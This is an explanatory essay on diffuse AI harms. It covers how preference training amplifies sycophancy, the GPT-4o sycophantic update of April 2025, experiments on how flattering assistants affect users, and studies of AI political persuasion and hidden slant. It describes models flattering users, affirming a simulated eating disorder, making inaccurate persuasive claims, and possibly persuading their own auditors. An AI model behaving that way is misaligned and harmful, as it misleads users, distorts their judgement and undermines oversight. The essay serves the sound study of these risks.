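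Useful products can also cause diffuse harm. Suppose an assistant correctly explains medical test results to a million people but leads 100 others to ignore a serious result. Those 100 errors could meet all four conditions even though the assistant does far more good than harm. Calling a harm diffuse therefore does not imply that the developer should withdraw the product. Bales notes that AI makes accidents worse overall only if it causes more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. If 300 of these people would have made the same mistake after searching the web, the assistant has reduced the number of errors by 200. The developer would still have good reason to fix the fault behind the remaining 100.

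### Why incident databases miss diffuse harm

Researchers often study AI failures through public databases, which define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database records an "alleged harm or near harm event", and AIAAIC, a similar collection, requires the event to be "sudden". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also allows a "series of events", which leaves more room for diffuse harm. The paper lists as an open problem how to count the harm when one model harms many people.

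The single-event rule affects what researchers find. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They warn that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in either database. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents and false statements by AI systems to 56. Flattery was not among the 14 kinds of failure they identified, but it could still be common or harmful, since sensational cases such as deepfakes are more likely to be reported.

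Editors of the AI Incident Database make exceptions for some harms to society as a whole, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024). One entry covers reports that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's result, though it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Even when the victims are known, an incident may have no clear boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could not say exactly when the harm started or ended, or whether to record one incident or one for each family.

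*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that combines records from three databases, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. It keeps two records separate when it is unclear whether they describe the same incident, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. This is a sensible way to preserve information about known events, but a harm that never produces a report has no record to merge or separate. The Grok images could become a single entry in the AI Incident Database because there was a recognisable outbreak to report. There is no comparable outbreak when a model has flattered people slightly since its release.

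A harm may become less visible as it becomes more common. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the course of an AI harm into phases, including an "endemic and unmitigated" phase in which incidents continue at a high rate relative to use and the harm becomes routine. Journalists have little reason to keep reporting routine harms, so a database that relies on news coverage could show fewer new cases while the harm continues.

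Sidhu and colleagues note that developers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, in which case finding them depends entirely on reports from the people affected, who may not have noticed anything wrong.

Researchers could instead record how often a harm occurs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Researchers would estimate the number of these conversations each year in which an AI system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They would not have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins, but they would need evidence from ordinary conversations as well as those that made the news.

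## Sycophancy: how training for approval causes it and what it does to users

The first condition for a diffuse harm is a common cause, and sycophancy meets it because it comes largely from a standard step in training. Even if raters only slightly prefer agreeable answers, training can turn that preference into a strong tendency in the model.

### How training amplifies a slight preference

The preference model, also known as a reward model, gives each answer a score r that accounts for raters' choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer a beats answer b:

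P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring answer win more often. The gap in scores equals the natural logarithm of the higher-scoring answer's odds of winning.

Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 52 times out of 100. The preference model then scores the flattering answer 0.08 higher, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, 52/48.

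If developers rewarded the score alone, the assistant would drift towards whatever the preference model happened to overrate, so they also penalise it for departing from the original model. Training then maximises

average score − t × (distance from the original model)

where t sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem, writing β for 1/t. The trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/t), and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when one compares two answers, so training multiplies the odds of flattery over candour by exp(gap/t).

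With a gap of 0.08 and a t of 0.05, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(1.6), or about five. If the original model flattered users in 20% of its answers, the odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 1.24, so the trained model flatters users in about 55%.

| Raters' preference (flattering to candid) | Penalty t | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering answers after training, starting from 20% |
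|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 52 to 48 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 55% |
| 52 to 48 | 0.02 | 55 | 93% |
| 48 to 52 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5% |

As the last row shows, the same process nearly eliminates flattery if raters lean slightly the other way.

The example assumes that all flattering answers have one score and all candid answers another. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes answers that agree with a user's false belief more common exactly when the average of exp(r/t) is higher among those answers than among answers that correct the user. If the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing the two average scores. If it is weak, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can raise the average enough that agreement increases even though corrections usually score better. If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little to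 amplify.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, training may not increase it. The average gap depends on the average logarithm of the odds, so one lopsided comparison can outweigh many close ones. Suppose that, for one question, raters prefer agreement by 52 to 48 in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer a very good correction by 90 to 10 in the tenth. The average is then about −0.15, so mild training would reduce agreement.

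### Whether real raters and preference models favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) provided the main evidence on raters. It analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. This held after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

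Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may favor agreeable answers. A rater may find such an answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and mark the correction as wrong. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this conjecture, but that is the situation with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, where users rate replies to their own messages.

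The researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a message disputing the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the answers that agreed with the user's error scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them.

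The researchers then had an assistant write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect. Its size in commercial products is less certain, because the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect training, and companies use their own preference models.

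### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse.

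OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, by OpenAI's count.

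OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update because users liked it, which it later called the wrong decision.

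By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

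The episode fits the theory but is not a clean test of it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no figure for how much sycophancy rose. It also shows why a sudden fault is easier to catch than one present from the start. Users could compare the new ChatGPT with the version they had used the week before. If the model had been equally flattering since its launch, they would have had no less flattering version to compare it with.

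### How often assistants take the user's side

The best-known study of ordinary users is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and included GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used three sets of prompts:

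- 3,027 general requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist;
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which had received a verdict against the writer;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

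On the advice questions, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than the human advisers did. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The study's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, is a difference in percentage points. The human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39% of cases, so a 49% relative increase would put the models at about 58%. A preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists model rates on these questions from 77% for Mistral-7B to 94% for DeepSeek. The average is about 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The results section of the *Science* paper gives the difference on advice questions as 48, one less than the abstract's figure.

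These rates leave out most of the answers. The researchers counted only explicit endorsements and objections, because human annotators could not reliably separate implicit support from neutrality. This excluded 57–86% of each model's answers to the advice questions, and 68% of the human ones. When every answer is counted, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user's actions in about 19% of its answers, against 12% for humans, and objected in only 2%, against 19% for humans. GPT-4o therefore differed from humans more in how rarely it objected than in how often it endorsed. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's actions in 39% of its answers.

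For the forum test, the researchers chose only posts with a verdict against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. They also made the models choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The models' rate of 51% shows that they were poor at recognising wrongdoing in these posts, but it does not by itself show sycophancy. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the rate was 56%.

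The models differed most on harmful actions. Qwen endorsed 22% of those on which it took a clear position, compared with 25% for Gemini, 29% for Claude, 57% for GPT-5 and 71% for DeepSeek. This threefold difference suggests that developers' choices affect how sycophantic a model is.

### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, registering their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In one dilemma, a man tells his parents about his wife's early pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Afterwards,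 all participants rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

The table gives the estimated difference that the flattering reply made on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
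| Imagined dilemma, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The live chat most closely resembles ordinary use, and it had the smallest effects. Participants who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They may have been harder to sway because they already had firm views about their own conflicts.

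Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. According to the preprint, the flattering model mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its live-chat messages.

A warm tone made no difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, so a label or a more formal style would probably not protect users. People who considered the adviser objective were affected more. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, perhaps because the models seldom said outright that the user was right. For example, one user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and the model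 replied that their behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Sycophancy also harms people who never used the assistant. If a user decides not to apologise after a quarrel, the friend or sister they quarrelled with is harmed too. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) treats this as a separate kind of harm, which a study of users alone would miss.

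### How far the experiments can be trusted

The weakest point of the experiments is that they lack a neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told one model to regard the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. If everyone began at 4 on the scale, a one-point difference could mean that flattery raised people to 5, that criticism lowered them to 3, or that both contributed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

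It is also unclear how often the extra confidence in the live chat was misplaced. Forum users had judged the imagined dilemmas, but nobody judged the participants' own conflicts. The researchers chose situations in which either side might have a good case, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

The experiments measured what people intended to do after a single interaction, not whether they later made up with their friends. Other research suggests that advice from AI affects behaviour. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites work by Landes and colleagues (2026), who found that people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. People may be less likely to reject badly justified advice when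 it flatters them, since they have less reason to examine an argument whose conclusion they like.

Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, raised another objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences, but doubts the human baseline. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's argument that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk to one another in real life, where they flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

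In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, published in the same issue, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is perfect, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, often all at once. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users expect neutrality from AI. The results held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. They say it is an open question whether close friends would have been more or less agreeable than the strangers.

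Meng's objection applies mainly to the estimate of how much more sycophantic AI is than people. The experiments compared two kinds of reply, so they needed no human baseline. Estimates of harm, however, should compare the assistant with whatever the user would otherwise have consulted. Someone who would have asked a blunt sister loses more by asking a flattering assistant than someone who would have asked an equally flattering friend.

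### What happens over several weeks

Longer trials have found smaller effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant one. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who led the *Science* study, co-authored it. Unlike the *Science* study, this trial included a neutral AI that presented several perspectives.

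The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They chose from topics about a person doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

People in the sycophantic group became almost as inclined to take personal problems to their AI as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody could notice such an effect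 in one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

Only one of the trial's four primary outcomes, the preference for AI advice, changed significantly. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly in how well understood by others they felt, how intellectually humble they were, or how highly they rated themselves. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as before, and their emotional well-being did not differ from the neutral group's. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so it deserves less confidence than a primary result.

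In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had talked once with a sycophantic AI about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who had talked with a neutral one, and they were no worse at considering the other person's perspective. This does not contradict the *Science* study, which measured different outcomes. But it raises the possibility that much of the difference in that study came from the critical AI making people doubt themselves.

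Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the effects were concentrated in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, and found no sign that they were. This makes it less likely that one of those groups was seriously harmed even though the average effects were small, but the trial was not designed to study people in a mental-health crisis.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK trial that tested dependence more directly. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. They asked 2,028 adults to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Relationship-seeking and sycophancy both appeal to people's wish for approval,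 but they are not the same, since a warm friend can disagree.

People who talked to a warm version of the AI reported more sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to a cold version, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and felt better understood, by 10 points. They also relied on the AI slightly more, by 3 points. The topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters relied on the AI nearly 9 points more than those who discussed politics.

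Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the month, they grew sadder at parting, even as they felt less understood. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less than they used to.

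Together with the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, these results suggest that a few weeks with a flattering or very warm AI can slightly increase people's attachment to it and their readiness to seek its advice. They do not show general damage to well-being. None of the studies lasted longer than a month, so they cannot show whether the effects would grow, level off or disappear over years of use.

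### How sycophantic newer models are

Most of this evidence concerns older models. Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has more recent figures, from conversations with Claude in March and April 2026.

Anthropic sampled a million conversations and found that about 6% were requests for personal guidance. An automated grader looked for signs of sycophancy: unwillingness to disagree, caving under pressure and undeserved praise. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

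At these rates, roughly five in every thousand conversations with Claude involve sycophantic personal guidance. That is several times the one-in-a-thousand rate in the earlier example of a slight fault, though not every sycophantic answer does harm.

The sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% when they did not. They pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, where Claude also heard only one side of the story. A person who keeps insisting that their partner is to blame is therefore more likely to get the answer they want, and may take it as considered, neutral advice.

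Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for its next models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. It also improved in other areas of guidance, as did Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions that it changed many things between versions and cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new examples.

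The 9% is compatible with the 79% that Cheng and colleagues measured for an older Claude model on advice questions, because the two studies counted different things. Cheng and colleagues counted every explicit endorsement, including deserved ones, and left out neutral answers. Anthropic counted only behaviour that its grader considered excessive, as a share of all guidance conversations. Anthropic's figures also have limits, since one Claude model graded the others and the company checked only a small subset by hand. Without a shared test, nobody can tell from these numbers whether the industry as a whole is improving.

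### Why developers have mixed incentives

Flattery makes a product more attractive, at least at first. In the experiments in *Science*, people rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return. In ordinary use, Claude's users also gave more approval than average to conversations that could distort their judgement. A developer that measures success by ratings and return visits will therefore tend to reward flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

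Offering users a choice of styles may not help much. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

But developers also have reasons to remove flattery. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, with some damage to its reputation. An assistant that praises every business plan is little use to people who need to know whether their plan will work, and they may switch to a more reliable product. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that commercial incentives may also change over time, because people's first impressions of a warm model overstated how engaging they would find it a month later. A company that measured satisfaction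 over months would have less reason to make its assistant ingratiating than one that relied on ratings of single answers.

In the same trial, moderately warm models were the most popular, and the warmest put people off. If flattery works similarly, competition would remove the crude kind that made GPT-4o notorious and leave a milder kind that users enjoy without noticing it. That would mean fewer embarrassing incidents, but much of the diffuse harm could remain.

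Fixing the fault is also technically difficult. Shapira and colleagues show that a developer could prevent training from increasing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with a gap of 0.08, a penalty of 0.08 would hold flattery at its original 20%, and reducing it further would take a larger penalty. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect undue agreement during training, which is hard because people often express their beliefs indirectly. If the detector made systematic mistakes, the assistant could learn to exploit them, for example by flattering users in ways the detector missed.

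A crude penalty could also teach an assistant to withhold agreement from people who are right. Someone who has decided to leave a violent partner needs support, and an assistant that raised objections for the sake of balance could do more harm than a flattering one. Developers therefore have to reduce only unwarranted agreement, which they cannot identify from users' ratings alone.

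## Persuasion: small shifts of opinion across large audiences

A sycophantic assistant mostly pushes people further towards what they already think, so its effects on left-wing and right-wing users would tend to offset each other in a national vote. An assistant with a political slant pushes all its users the same way, so even very small shifts add up.

### When persuasion wrongs people

Persuading people with good evidence helps them, but persuasion wrongs them when it is deceptive, covert or against their interests. Deceptive persuasion relies on false statements or false impressions, and covert persuasion relies on people not noticing the influence. An assistant can also be truthful and open but still act against a person's interests, for example by telling someone trying to quit gambling about every jackpot won that week. Good reasons are ones that people would still accept if they knew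 what the persuader wanted and what it had left out.

Selective use of true facts is a harder case. Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Of ten good studies, five find job losses and five do not. The assistant accurately describes four that found losses and mentions no others. The voter checks every statement, finds them all true and changes their mind.

A campaign leaflet could make the same selection without deceiving anyone, because readers know that a leaflet argues for one side. The voter expected a fair summary from the assistant, so its answer deceived them about the evidence even though it contained no false statement.

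Every answer leaves something out. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any writing assistant has to choose which framings, examples or arguments to present. An omission wrongs the user only if the missing facts could have changed their judgement and they had no reason to expect a one-sided answer. Omissions cause diffuse harm only if they also favour the same side across many conversations. People will often disagree about whether omissions favour one side, because they disagree about what a fair summary would contain.

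Experiments suggest that selection and framing are enough to change opinions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to alter US defence spending while talking to a chatbot. People whose chatbot framed the question around particular values made significantly different choices from people whose chatbot was neutral. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. A developer that tested only for factual errors would miss this influence.

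### How far a conversation can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which were instructed to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by almost 12 points, measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

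The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it information about the user added less than half a point, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring its arguments to them.

Training also made models more persuasive. In one study, researchers trained a reward model to predict changes in belief instead of approval. At each turn, the assistant wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model.

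The same methods tended to make the models less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the model was told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

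The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors may arise because a model that has to produce many claims soon runs out of well-supported ones.

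Views about candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among the candidate's opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had effects of more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on it.

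Newer models have outperformed both professional advertising and skilled people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling models to focus on information made some more persuasive but made GPT models less so, which means the link between facts and persuasion does not hold for every model.

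*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

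In that study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

A change of opinion does not always lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If voting works similarly, a slanted assistant might affect who turns out as well as which candidate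 people prefer.

### Influence through writing tools

In most of these experiments, the AI argued openly for one side. Writing assistants can influence people less visibly, by suggesting how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

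*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University, describes two experiments with 2,582 people on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI assistant's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The same suggestions had less effect when people simply read them as plain text, so part of the influence came from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. However, Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text.

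Participants' attitudes shifted even when the researchers told them, either before or after the task, that the assistant was biased. This is a problem for any policy that relies on labels, because people may be unable to correct for an influence even when they know about it and want to resist it.

The Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that a biased model could sway a population's position on a policy if enough people used it. But the researchers in these experiments gave their assistants a strong and consistent slant. *Reactive Writers* calls such an assistant an "analytic extreme", useful for observing how the influence works. A commercial tool that leans slightly one way on some topics would probably have a smaller effect, but these experiments do not show how much smaller.

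### Where a slant comes from

A slant in a model's answers can come from training data, a developer's choice, or an aim the model acquired by accident. The remedy would differ in each case, even though a voter might receive the same answer.

The *PNAS Nexus* study of history summaries is direct evidence that training is a source of bias, because nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers think ideological leanings in the training text carry over into the model and subtly affect how it frames events. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stay factual. This happened in several countries and with different models. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances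 in what models "know".

Neither result measures an assistant's overall political slant. The accuracy gap, for example, shows how well models argue each side when told to, not which side they favour when a user asks a neutral question. Researchers can measure slant by comparing a model's answers to political questions with a neutral position, but people disagree about where neutral is. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) avoided this problem by measuring a model's effect on voters directly. The researchers asked 935 registered US voters to divide 100% between Joe Biden and Donald Trump before and after five exchanges about politics with a model that had no instructions to persuade them, then calculated the average change.

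Even this measure needs careful interpretation, because a fair account of the evidence can also move people in one direction. The results also date quickly. The study used Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, which developers have since replaced several times, and each replacement may favor different views. Developers or regulators would have to repeat the test with every major release.

Other experiments show what a developer could do on purpose. In a study of 299 Republicans and Democrats, covered in GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, researchers gave ChatGPT a partisan slant without telling participants. They added hidden instructions to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat", according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. The biased versions significantly influenced opinions on obscure subjects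 such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Models also seem to argue whichever side they are given. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, they never refused the persuasion task they were assigned.

These findings show that a deliberate slant would work, and that a few hidden words can be enough to produce it. They are not evidence that any company has introduced one.

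A model could also acquire and pursue a political aim that nobody chose. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them. Researchers did not observe this in any of the experiments described here, because they either chose which side the AI would argue for or studied biases left by its training data. The case for this risk therefore rests on argument. Sycophancy shows that training can give a model an aim its developers did not want, but that aim is approval, which has no fixed political direction.

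### How 100,000 votes can appear and vanish

Suppose an election has 100 million voters, and 10% of them discuss it with a slanted assistant. If those conversations produce a net shift of one percentage point towards a candidate, the candidate gains 100,000 votes:

100,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 100,000

If all of these people would otherwise have voted for the other candidate, the margin changes by 200,000 votes. About 99 in 100 users would have voted the same way anyway.

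The result depends heavily on each number. The table changes the example one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Net votes gained |
|---|---|
| Original example | 100,000 |
| The assistant reaches 1% of voters instead of 10% | 10,000 |
| A third of the shift remains on election day | 33,000 |
| 14% of the shift remains on election day | 14,000 |
| The assistant reaches 1% of voters, and 14% of the shift remains | 1,400 |
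| A rival assistant shifts another 8% of voters equally far the other way | 20,000 |
| A rival assistant shifts another 10% of voters equally far the other way | 0 |
| The assistant reaches 50% of voters and has no rival | 500,000 |

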